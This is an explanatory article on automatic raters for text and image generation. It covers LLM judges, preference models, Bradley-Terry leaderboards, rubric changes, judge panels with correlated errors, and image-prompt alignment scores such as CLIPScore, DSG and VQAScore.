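# Auto-Raters as Stand-Ins for Human Preference in Text and Image Generation

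## What an auto-rater does

An auto-rater is a model that judges the output of other models in place of a person. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a translation, a summary or a picture, and the judgement may be a score, a ticked checklist or a choice between two candidates. Developers use auto-raters to find out which of their systems people would like better and to steer those systems towards output that people would like. Both uses rely on the auto-rater's judgements resembling people's.

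An auto-rater can disagree with people even on ordinary material. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a test set for auto-raters, includes a prompt that asks for a cloudy sky, a tall metal pole and a green road sign with arrows to the airport, the museum, a shopping plaza and other places. FLUX 1.1, an image model from Black Forest Labs, produced picture A, and Google's Imagen 4 produced picture B. The human judgment favored B because in A some words were on the wrong sign, "MUSEUM" was misspelled "MUSEM" and the top sign contained gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model that many benchmarks use as a judge, received the same prompt and pictures but picked A, explaining that the signs were similar and the sky in A was more pleasing.

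Preferring the nicer sky isn't absurd, but most of the prompt concerned what the sign should show. GPT-4o either missed the spelling errors or gave them little weight, and we can't tell which from its verdict alone. Models do sometimes agree with people. On another prompt from the same test set, which asked for pictures and text showing how a field of crops grows, GPT-5 and the human annotators preferred the same answer for much the same reason: its pictures matched its text.

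### Two kinds of rating, two uses

The generator is the system whose output is being judged, and the prompt is the request it responds to. A single-item rating assesses one output by itself, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10. A pairwise rating is a choice between two outputs for the same prompt, sometimes with a tie allowed. The names for these vary widely. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "single-sided" or "pointwise" evaluation and the second "side-by-side" evaluation.

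Each format has drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of generators, so ten generators make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Single-item scores avoid that problem, but they can miss small differences between two outputs, and they tend to shift when a developer swaps one judging model for another. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether the winner was any good, since both road signs might have been unreadable. Whether raters can declare a tie matters too. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, piloted three versions of a web app where people choose between generated pictures: four pictures without ties, two without ties, and two with ties. The last version produced the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged.

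Kirstain and colleagues trained an auto-rater called PickScore on those users' choices and used it for both of the purposes auto-raters serve, one of which is measurement. They ranked 45 image generators (four underlying models at various settings) using PickScore, then ranked them again using about 14,000 choices from real users. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

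The other use was adaptation, which means using ratings to change a generator's weights or prompt, or to choose among its outputs. For each of 100 prompts, the team generated 100 pictures by combining five random starting points with twenty wordings of the prompt, then kept the picture with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to an ordinary picture from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time. This method left the generator's weights unchanged, but developers can also train the generator to make outputs that the auto-rater scores highly more probable.

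### From votes to a leaderboard

A pairwise verdict compares two outputs for one prompt, and turning thousands of these verdicts into a ranking of generators requires a statistical model. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where anyone can compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed generators answer side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learns the names only after voting, so that reputation can't influence the choice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of over 3 million votes about two years after the site opened. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to hold so many different voters to one grading scale.

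Raw win rates would make a poor ranking, because a generator that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Chiang and colleagues therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in the ranking of sports teams. It gives each generator a single number, its strength *s*, and makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their strengths:

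$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives the stronger generator 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives it 0.88. Only differences matter, so one generator's strength can be set to zero and the others measured relative to it. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

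Suppose A wins 60 of its 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 60 of its 100 with C. A win probability of 0.6 corresponds to a lead of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40, so the fitted strengths are 0.81 for A, 0.405 for B and 0 for C. From these strengths, the model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although the two have not been compared. If they are then compared 100 times and A wins only 50, no three strengths can reproduce all the results. The best fit gives A 53% against B, B 53% against C and A 57% against C, which is about seven points off each observed result. The model gives each generator a single strength, so it can't represent C doing unusually well against A in particular.

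Arena publishes its ratings on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Leaderboards make differences in these ratings look more decisive than they are. In the table in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that started the site, GPT-4-Turbo is first with 1217 and GPT-4-0613 is second with 1153. That 64-point gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 59%. The last model in the table, with 1016, would still be expected to win about a quarter of its votes against GPT-4-Turbo.

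Arena began with Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. LMSYS dropped Elo because most language models don't change after release and the site has the complete record of votes, so a single calculation can use all the votes and ignore their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Chiang and colleagues also reweight the votes, because the site shows some pairs more often than others, and compute a margin of error for each generator's strength. A generator's rank is one plus the number of rivals whose margin lies entirely above its own.

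The same calculation works with an auto-rater's verdicts in place of the visitors' votes, and it yields a leaderboard that looks just like the human one. Many auto-raters are also trained with this formula, with individual outputs as the players instead of generators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls this second use less straightforward. Ranking chatbots only requires estimating the strengths of the contestants, whereas an auto-rater has to score outputs that have never been in a contest.

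### Why developers replace people

Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for preferences but also "exceptionally slow and costly". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a generator appears on the leaderboard. In early 2024 the site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across more than fifty generators. For the three kinds of task in their test set that involve producing or editing images, Hu and colleagues gathered about 17,700 judgements from paid annotators, three for each of 5,900 pairs. They discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference, which left 3,000, so each usable pair took nearly six judgements. By contrast, in *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) ran an automatic measure that processed roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute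 on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, 17,700 pairs would take under five minutes, though speed doesn't show how good the verdicts are.

Human raters also differ from one another, even when they look at the same example. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (2024), a paper on auto-raters for a fixed set of test items, lists cost, subjectivity and high variability between raters among the limits of human evaluation.

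The number of labels needed grows much faster once developers want to know *where* a generator does well. The Bradley-Terry model ignores the prompt, so it gives generator A the same chance of beating generator B on a sonnet as on a tax question. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that one average per generator hides too much, and their estimates for two image generators, Imagen and Muse, support this. Many of the prompts on which Imagen had a large lead were requests for text inside the picture, while many of those on which Muse led involved counting objects.

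Finding such differences with human votes alone would take a very large number of votes. Telling a true 60% preference from an even split on a single prompt takes about 100 votes, because the standard error of a win rate over 100 votes is five percentage points. Comparing one pair of generators on a thousand prompts therefore takes 100,000 votes. At its early-2024 pace, Arena would have needed 50 to 100 days to collect that many, with every visitor voting on that one pair. Adaptation also requires many judgments. Even a small experiment by Kirstain and colleagues, which chose the best of 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts, meant scoring 10,000 pictures.

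Auto-raters still depend on human work, but much of it is done before the rating starts, and developers can reuse it many times. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained their auto-raters on more than 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that an auto-rater needs a lot of good human data to be accurate on individual prompts, not just on average.

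### From word overlap to model judges

Automatic evaluation is older than auto-raters of this kind. BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) score a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference, so they penalise good answers that use different words and can't be used where no reference exists. For pictures, the standard measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and ignores the prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues had people rank pictures from nine image generators, this measure's ranking correlated with theirs at −0.90, so it gave better scores to roughly the generators that people liked least. CLIPScore (2021) needs no reference. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, to compute how well an image and a text match. Hessel and colleagues built it to judge captions for a given image,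 and researchers later used it to judge images for a given prompt. Such a measure is an alignment score, and a picture can match its prompt without anyone liking it much. Two more approaches became established in 2023. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are preference models, which learn from human comparisons to give each output a number. Zheng and colleagues studied prompted judges, which are general models such as GPT-4 given written instructions to score or compare answers. Auto-raters were part of public leaderboards by July 2026, when Arena introduced provisional scores based on a preference model's votes until enough human votes arrive.

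A reader of a leaderboard, or a developer tuning a generator, may now be looking at preferences that no person expressed. Whether a model's verdict counts as evidence of what people prefer depends partly on which people. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and Pick-a-Pic's users had a picture in mind when they wrote their prompts. Hu and colleagues hired professional annotators, and the "expert" raters in the PickScore experiments were the researchers' friends and colleagues. An auto-rater may match one of these groups better than another, and the groups don't fully agree among themselves, which limits how much agreement anyone can expect from a model.

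The effect of an auto-rater's errors also depends on their pattern. If GPT-4o's vote for the better sky was an isolated error, and its other errors favour other generators about equally, a ranking built from thousands of its votes could still be right. If it regularly overlooks misspelt signs, every generator with weak lettering and attractive skies benefits, and more votes will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A developer who tunes a generator to those votes would have no reason to expect its spelling to improve.

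## How text auto-raters reach a verdict

The instructions given to a prompted judge set out the task, the standard and the form of the answer, and they partly determine what it overlooks. Changing any part of them can change the verdict. A preference model takes no instructions and applies the one standard it learned in training. Developers also train some language models specifically to judge, and these still take instructions and answer in words.

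### From instruction to verdict

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to grade summaries of news articles. Their prompt begins with an instruction to rate one summary on one metric, followed by the criterion for that metric. Coherence, for example, is scored from 1 to 5, and a summary should build from sentence to sentence instead of heaping up related facts. Then comes a list of steps, such as identifying the article's main topic and checking whether the summary presents it in a logical order. The model generated these steps itself from the instruction and the criterion. The article and the summary come next, and the prompt ends with a form where the model fills in a score after the word "Coherence".

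Removing parts of the prompt showed how much they contributed. With the full prompt, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without the generated steps, the correlation was 0.500, so the steps helped only a little on this task. Without the description, it was 0.479.

G-Eval uses the same steps for every summary and has the model output only a score. Other judges first write some reasoning about the particular answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so only reasoning written before the verdict can affect it. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that a model's scores correlate better with human scores when it writes its feedback first.

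A reference answer in the prompt also helps auto-raters agree with people. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had eleven open-source models score answers from 1 to 5, then converted the scores into preferences. These matched human labels 67.8% of the time without a reference answer and 73.6% with one. The judge uses the reference as a guide, so a good answer in different words needn't lose marks as it would with BLEU.

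Finally, a program has to find the verdict in the model's text, a step called parsing. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) describes using simple rules to extract the number from replies such as "score: 70" followed by an explanation. Kim and colleagues found that models without training on feedback often ignored the required format, and they reran those models until a usable score appeared. Rerunning them made the comparison fair but hid a failure that ordinary users would have had to deal with. The problem has since become rare. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that parsing failed for fewer than 0.1% of the judgements from nine recent models.

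One verdict can take several calls to the model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes how the released Prometheus judge works. The judge compares answers A and B, then compares them again in the opposite order, because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. If the two verdicts agree, that is the result. If they don't, the judge scores each answer separately, for a total of four calls.

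### What each format gains and loses

Scoring an output from 1 to 5 takes one model call and gives some idea of its quality, but the scale is coarse. Liu and colleagues noticed that one digit, such as 3, often dominates, and that models return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many outputs therefore tie. A developer can ask for a wider range, like the 0-to-100 scale in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), but a model may still use only part of it.

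G-Eval's remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score before it picks one. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose the model gives one summary a 10% chance of a 2, 60% of a 3 and 30% of a 4, and gives another summary 30%, 60% and 10% for the same scores. The most probable score is 3 for both, but weighting each score by its probability gives averages of 3.2 and 2.8.

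GPT-4 didn't expose its token probabilities at the time, so the team ran each prompt 20 times and counted how often each score came up. This costs twenty times as much and adds noise. In the example, a 20-run estimate of the 3.2 would have a standard error of about 0.13, a third of the gap between the two summaries. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) still used the 20-run estimate two years later. Weighting raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, whose probabilities the team could read directly, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

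A rater that compares two answers doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means, because it can judge each answer against the other. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, found that showing a model both answers improved its preference accuracy by up to 18.0% over showing it one at a time. Adding three graded examples to the single-answer prompt didn't close the gap. Models that saw both answers still graded each one separately, so the benefit came from seeing them together and didn't require a forced choice.

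*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that single scores tended to do better than pairwise comparisons and were cheaper. Models rated texts for qualities such as grandstanding, and each single score was an average weighted by token probabilities. In the pairwise condition, models only picked a winner for each comparison, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate scores from those choices. The two studies' results may differ because probability weighting had already recovered the small differences that make comparison useful. The studies also used different texts and qualities, so neither settles which format is better in general.

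A checklist breaks the judgement into yes/no questions, such as whether a response contains exactly two tables. Answering each question is easier than assigning an overall grade, and the developer can see which requirement the response failed. But someone has to write the questions and decide how to combine the results. The usual score is the share of yeses, which gives a trivial requirement the same weight as a vital one.

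### Changing the rubric

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured how changing a rubric affects how closely auto-raters agree with people. A rubric is a set of criteria with a description of each level of performance. The team kept existing human ratings fixed and changed only the auto-raters' rubric, reasoning that people and models may need different instructions to apply the same standard.

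One task was essay scoring, using three of the eight questions in ASAP, a collection of more than 21,000 school essays. Eighth-graders wrote an argument for question 1, and tenth-graders responded to a passage for questions 4 and 6. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and a companion dataset, ASAP++, adds human scores for separate criteria such as organisation and word choice.

The other task was instruction following, using the InfoBench dataset. Three experts had judged five models' answers to each of 50 instructions, once with an overall score from 1 to 5 and once with a checklist. The auto-raters were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both far behind the best models of 2026. The team averaged each auto-rater's possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, much as G-Eval does.

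For the separate criteria, they tried three versions of the prompt. The first put all the criteria in one call, and the second used a separate call for each. The third, "edited" version kept the separate calls and added three scored examples (one high, one middling, one low) and, for the essays, more of the guidance that human raters had received. For question 1, that guidance included advice to score what a student had completed even if the essay seemed unfinished.

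Kendall's tau measures agreement by checking whether two raters put each pair of outputs in the same order. A tau of 1 means they always do, and 0 means their orderings are unrelated. If there are no ties, 0.5 means they order three pairs in four the same way. The table gives the tau between auto-raters and people, averaged over the criteria for each essay question.

| Task | Auto-rater | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | Edited |
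|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay question 1 | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Essay question 1 | Llama | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Essay question 4 | GPT-4o | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| Essay question 4 | Llama | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Essay question 6 | GPT-4o | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Essay question 6 | Llama | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
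| Instruction following | Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Examples and context helped GPT-4o with the essays. The edited prompt did significantly better than separate calls alone on all thirteen criteria across the three questions. The largest gain over the single call was for word choice on question 1, from 0.439 to 0.554. For Llama, the edited prompt did significantly better than separate calls alone on two criteria and significantly worse on three.

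Huynh and colleagues suggest that examples and context helped ground the scores. A rubric can list good organisation as a criterion, but a scored essay shows how much organisation raters expect from an eighth-grader. The instruction-following results fit this explanation, because the examples there came with different checklist questions from the ones the model had to answer, and they made almost no difference. Since the edited essay prompt added examples and context together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

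Separate calls also helped because a model that scores several criteria in one reply generates each score from text that includes the earlier ones, so a poor early score can affect the rest. For Llama, separate calls did significantly better on eleven of the thirteen essay criteria. For GPT-4o, they did so on only six, and the single call did better on four, three of which came first or second in the list. The effect was much larger for checklists, where models that answered all the questions at once leaned heavily towards "yes".

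The overall rubrics for the essays contained 10 to 18 examples, which the team cut to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people then fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on question 1 and fell slightly on question 4, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on question 6. The examples for questions 1 and 4 had included explanations of their scores, but those for question 6 had not, so the explanations may matter more than the number of examples. The overall rubric for instruction following had no examples. Adding three raised agreement from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, though neither increase was statistically significant.

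Breaking a judgement into parts didn't reliably improve it. GPT-4o's overall scores for instruction following had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall scores, while the share of yeses on its checklist (with separate calls) had a tau of 0.474. Much of the problem seems to come from the checklist itself, because the experts' yeses had a tau of only 0.534 with their own overall scores. Agreement among the experts mattered more than any edit to the overall rubric. Without examples, GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 on answers that all three experts scored the same and 0.220 on those where all three scores differed.

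### Preference models

A preference model usually starts as a language model too, but a developer replaces the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The model scores each answer separately, and training adjusts its weights so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability, and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

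$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The loss falls if the first score rises or the second falls, and the size of its gradient with respect to each score is one minus the probability, here 0.31. If training changes the scores to 1.3 and 0.3, the probability becomes 0.73 and the loss 0.31.

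If the model had scored the same two answers the wrong way round, the probability would have been 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the push 0.69, more than twice as strong. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. People labelled some of these pairs carelessly, but the push from those pairs is just as strong.

Only differences between scores matter, as with the strengths of generators, so a score of 1.2 isn't good or bad in itself. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so it gives little reason to compare scores across prompts. The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties, and it treats a narrow majority like a unanimous choice unless the developer trains on the spread of opinion.

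A preference model is quick because it writes nothing, but it gives no reasons, and its user can't ask it to judge by a different criterion. Its accuracy can also vary widely with the kind of comparison. In tests by Kim and colleagues, UltraRM, a preference model with 13 billion parameters, matched people's choices 83.7% of the time on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while Mixtral, a general model working from a prompt, matched them 77.4% of the time. On human judgements of chatbot conversations, excluding ties, UltraRM's agreement fell to 56.0%, only slightly better than chance, while Mixtral's was 71.4%.

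### Language models trained to judge

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can teach a language model to judge while keeping its ability to follow instructions. Vu and colleagues turned their collection of human judgements into 102 tasks, each with an instruction, material to judge and the expected answer in words. In one example, a summary describes a sculpture of a woman "sitting on a concrete plinth", and the expected answer is that the article doesn't support this because it never mentions a plinth. The resulting models, called FLAMe, can therefore judge a single aspect of a text on request. After 50 more training steps on pairwise preferences, one version scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o.

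Kim and colleagues relied more on models for their training material. Their Feedback Collection has 20,000 instructions, each with five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5. They made pairwise examples by pairing each instruction's answers in every combination, and GPT-4 wrote the comparisons. They then trained one copy of a model on scores and another on pairs, and merged the two sets of weights, which worked better than training one model on both. The smaller version of the resulting model, Prometheus 2, has 7 billion parameters. Its scores had a correlation of 0.545 with human scores on the FLASK test, compared with 0.377 for a general model of the same size and 0.679 for GPT-4. Vu and colleagues avoided model-written judgements because these can pass on the biases of the model that wrote them to the model being trained.

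Later developers have trained judges on the judges' own reasoning. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, had a model write four critiques with verdicts for each item, kept one whose verdict was correct, trained the model on it and repeated this with new items. The method requires only a known correct verdict for each item, so they could use 2.5 million examples, but it rewards poor arguments that happen to reach the right answer. This training produced FARE-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, where a judge must choose correctly between two responses in both orders. That was higher than the general model gpt-oss-20B (59.4%) but well below GPT-5, a much stronger general model working from a prompt (84.9%).

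Reinforcement learning is another way to train on verdicts alone. *JudgePanel* (2026) lists several judges trained this way, including JudgeLRM, Think-J and J1. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had a judge write eight responses about the same pair of stories, then trained it to favor the kind of response that reached the correct verdict. The correct verdicts came from another auto-rater, which agreed with votes on Reddit 79% of the time, so the judge's accuracy doesn't measure agreement with people. This training raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%.

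### Repeated samples and panels

A judge that writes its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same pair, so a developer can run it several times and take a majority vote. Raychev and colleagues tried this with 5 and 16 runs and found modest gains. Voting reduces random variation, but it won't correct a mistake that the judge makes in most runs.

A panel of different models might judge better than a single model. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported that several smaller models from different families beat a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. But one biased judge can skew the panel's average score. If four judges give an answer 2 and a fifth always gives 5, the mean is 2.6, while the median is still 2. *RoPoLL* (Acharya and Pan, 2026) therefore replaces the plain average with one that limits the influence of outliers.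 This helped when some judges were biased, but the plain average was best when the judges' errors were only random noise.

Neither kind of average helps much when most of the panel makes the same mistake. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. For a panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly:

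$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding any number of similar judges would raise that only to about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli attributes the conflict with Verga and colleagues to what each panel was compared with, since a panel easily beats its average member but its weaker members can outvote its best one. A developer needs human labels to identify the best member.

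Better models still make correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, combined the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, below the models' individual average of 71%.

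Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues ran a panel of ten judges, five smaller open models with two prompts each, on 100 pairs of answers. When they counted the 1,000 votes as separate evidence, the difference between the preferred and rejected answers was statistically significant, with a *z* of 2.03 against the usual threshold of 1.96. When they counted each pair once, *z* fell to 1.52. Of many such samples from one part of RewardBench, 28% gave a significant result only when each vote was counted separately.

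## How image auto-raters score a picture

Suppose a prompt asks for "three red cups to the left of a blue book", and a generator makes two pictures. Picture A shows this but is slightly blurred and dully lit. Picture B is sharp and warmly lit but has four cups. Picture A matches the prompt better, while picture B has better technical quality, meaning freedom from blur, noise and distortion. People might prefer either one. A teacher who needs an illustration for a counting exercise would have to choose A, but someone looking for a kitchen poster might not notice the extra cup.

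Prompt match, technical quality and liking are separate things, and an auto-rater's name rarely shows which it measures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts image raters along similar lines. Some score how well a picture fits its prompt, while others score quality or beauty and ignore the prompt. ARNIQA, for example, learned from degraded pictures to detect distortions, and the LAION aesthetic predictor applies a linear formula to the output of CLIP's image network. Both would probably favour B, and would give it the same score for any prompt. Preference models such as PickScore learn from people's choices, which mix match, quality and taste in unknown proportions.

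### Comparing two vectors

CLIPScore measures match. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector, a list of 512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used. That version works on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, so a small cup may fill only one patch. During training, the vectors of a picture and its own caption move towards the same direction, while those of mismatched pictures and captions move apart. The score is:

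$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}), 0)$$

Here **c** is the vector for the text, with "A photo depicts" added at the start, and **v** is the vector for the picture. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores from 0 to 1.

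If the prompt about the cups had a cosine of 0.31 with picture A and 0.32 with picture B, A would score 0.775 and B would win with 0.80. The formula gives no special weight to the number of cups. The fourth cup lowers B's score only if it turns the picture's vector away from the text's, and sharper cups or a more typical composition could easily turn it back.

CLIP's vectors carry little reliable information about how many objects a picture shows. *CountVideoBench* (2026) cites tests in which CLIP failed to match pictures to captions of the form "a photo of N objects", even when N was small. It also cites a study that found that CLIP's predicted counts cluster around a few common values, whatever the objects are.

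CLIP's training helps explain this. At each step, the model has to pick the right caption for a picture from a batch. If the other captions describe a dog, a beach and a wedding, "cups" and "book" are enough to identify the right one, and "three" makes no difference. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives this as a reason such models can ignore words that occur in their training data. Captions also mention exact numbers less often as the numbers grow, because people write "several" or "a group of" instead, and the models in that study counted small numbers better than large ones. Three cups are therefore easier than nine, but the models still had trouble with the rest of the prompt, handling "left" and "right" less well than "on" and "under".

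CLIP is much better at detecting which objects are present than how they are arranged. Hessel and colleagues gave it pairs of captions in which one had a single wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", and it scored the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tested captions with the right words in the wrong places, where guessing would be correct half the time. CLIP scored the correct caption higher 62% of the time when the captions differed in which object had which attribute, and 56% when they differed in spatial relations. A picture of blue cups to the right of a red book contains nearly everything the prompt names, so CLIPScore could rate it about as highly as picture A.

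CLIP has been called a "bag of words" because of this behaviour, since it treats a caption much like an unordered list. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the problem in the comparison between text and picture. Each network's own vectors distinguish red cups with a blue book from blue cups with a red book, but the distinction is largely lost when the cosine compares a text vector with a picture vector. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) lists conditions that an ideal set of vectors would have to meet, including different vectors for pictures that show the same objects in different positions, and concludes from geometry that a space like CLIP's can't satisfy them all. If that is right, a larger CLIP with the same kind of score would still confuse some arrangements.

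### Asking questions about the picture

Question-answering raters also measure how well a picture matches its prompt, but they check the prompt piece by piece. TIFA, from 2023, uses a language model to write questions about the prompt and their expected answers, such as "How many cups are there?" and "three". A second model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. TIFA also discards questions that a text-only model can't answer correctly from the prompt, because those would test the question writer more than the picture.

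DSG, or Davidsonian Scene Graph, followed later in 2023 and reduces the prompt to yes/no questions that each test one fact. For the cups, they might be:

- Are there cups?
- Are there three cups?
- Are the cups red?
- Is there a book?
- Is the book blue?
- Are the cups to the left of the book?

If the answering model answers correctly for both pictures, picture A gets six yeses and a score of 1, while picture B gets five and a score of 0.83. B could therefore score higher than A on CLIPScore but lower on DSG, and DSG's answers would also show that the number of cups was wrong. The margin is modest because the number of cups has the same weight as the colour of the book. A generator that always drew the wrong number of objects but got everything else right would still average 0.83 on prompts like this one.

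DSG also records which questions depend on others. Suppose a third picture has three red cups but no book. A model that answers questions about pictures may still reply "yes" to "Is the book blue?", since the question implies that a book exists. DSG counts the answers to that question and to the one about the cups being left of the book as "no", because both depend on there being a book. The picture then scores 0.5, instead of the 0.83 it would get if the model mistakenly answered "yes" to both.

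The generated questions can be incomplete or wrong. A language model might leave out a question about the cups' position, or include one about a table that the prompt never mentioned. Gecko, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, is designed to prevent both mistakes. It marks the words in the prompt that describe something visible and generates questions to cover them, then uses another model to remove questions that the prompt doesn't support. It also scores with the answering model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers, so a "yes" with a low probability adds less to the score than one with a high probability.

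VQAScore, also from 2024, replaces the list of questions with a single question, whether the picture shows "three red cups to the left of a blue book". The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes". If that probability were 0.85 for A and 0.40 for B, those would be their scores. One question takes less compute than six, no question writer can leave anything out, and the model can process the whole phrase at once. But a score of 0.40 doesn't show whether the number, the colour or the position lowered it.

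All four methods depend on how accurately the answering model reads the image. If it counts B's four cups as three, DSG gives B full marks, and the detailed list of answers makes the mistake look well supported. CountVideoBench notes that many models for answering questions about pictures or video process the image with CLIP or similar networks, whose weakness at counting carries over. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that mixing several types of object made counting harder, and even a prompt about cups and a book involves two types. The paper tested models available in 2025, and a developer can swap in a newer answering model without changing the rest of the method.

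None of these methods penalises picture A for its blur, as long as the answering model can still recognise the cups. This is correct for an alignment score, but a developer would be wrong to treat that score as a measure of which picture people would prefer.

### Learning from people's choices

PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 are preference models that take a prompt and a picture and output one number. Developers trained them on human comparisons of pictures, much as they train text preference models on comparisons of answers. The models differ in who compared the pictures, what those people had to do and how the model combines the prompt with the picture.

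| Model | Voters | Task | Amount of data | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (2023) | Users of a public web app, with their own prompts | Choose the preferred picture of two, or a tie | More than 500,000 choices | CLIP |
| ImageReward (2023) | Trained annotators from a data-labelling company | Rate each picture for match, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank them all | 136,892 pairs | BLIP |
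| HPSv2 (2023) | Annotators | Rank pictures by quality and match, with quality taking priority | About 798,000 choices | CLIP |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Annotators | Choose the preferred picture of two | 1.17 million comparisons | A Qwen vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters |

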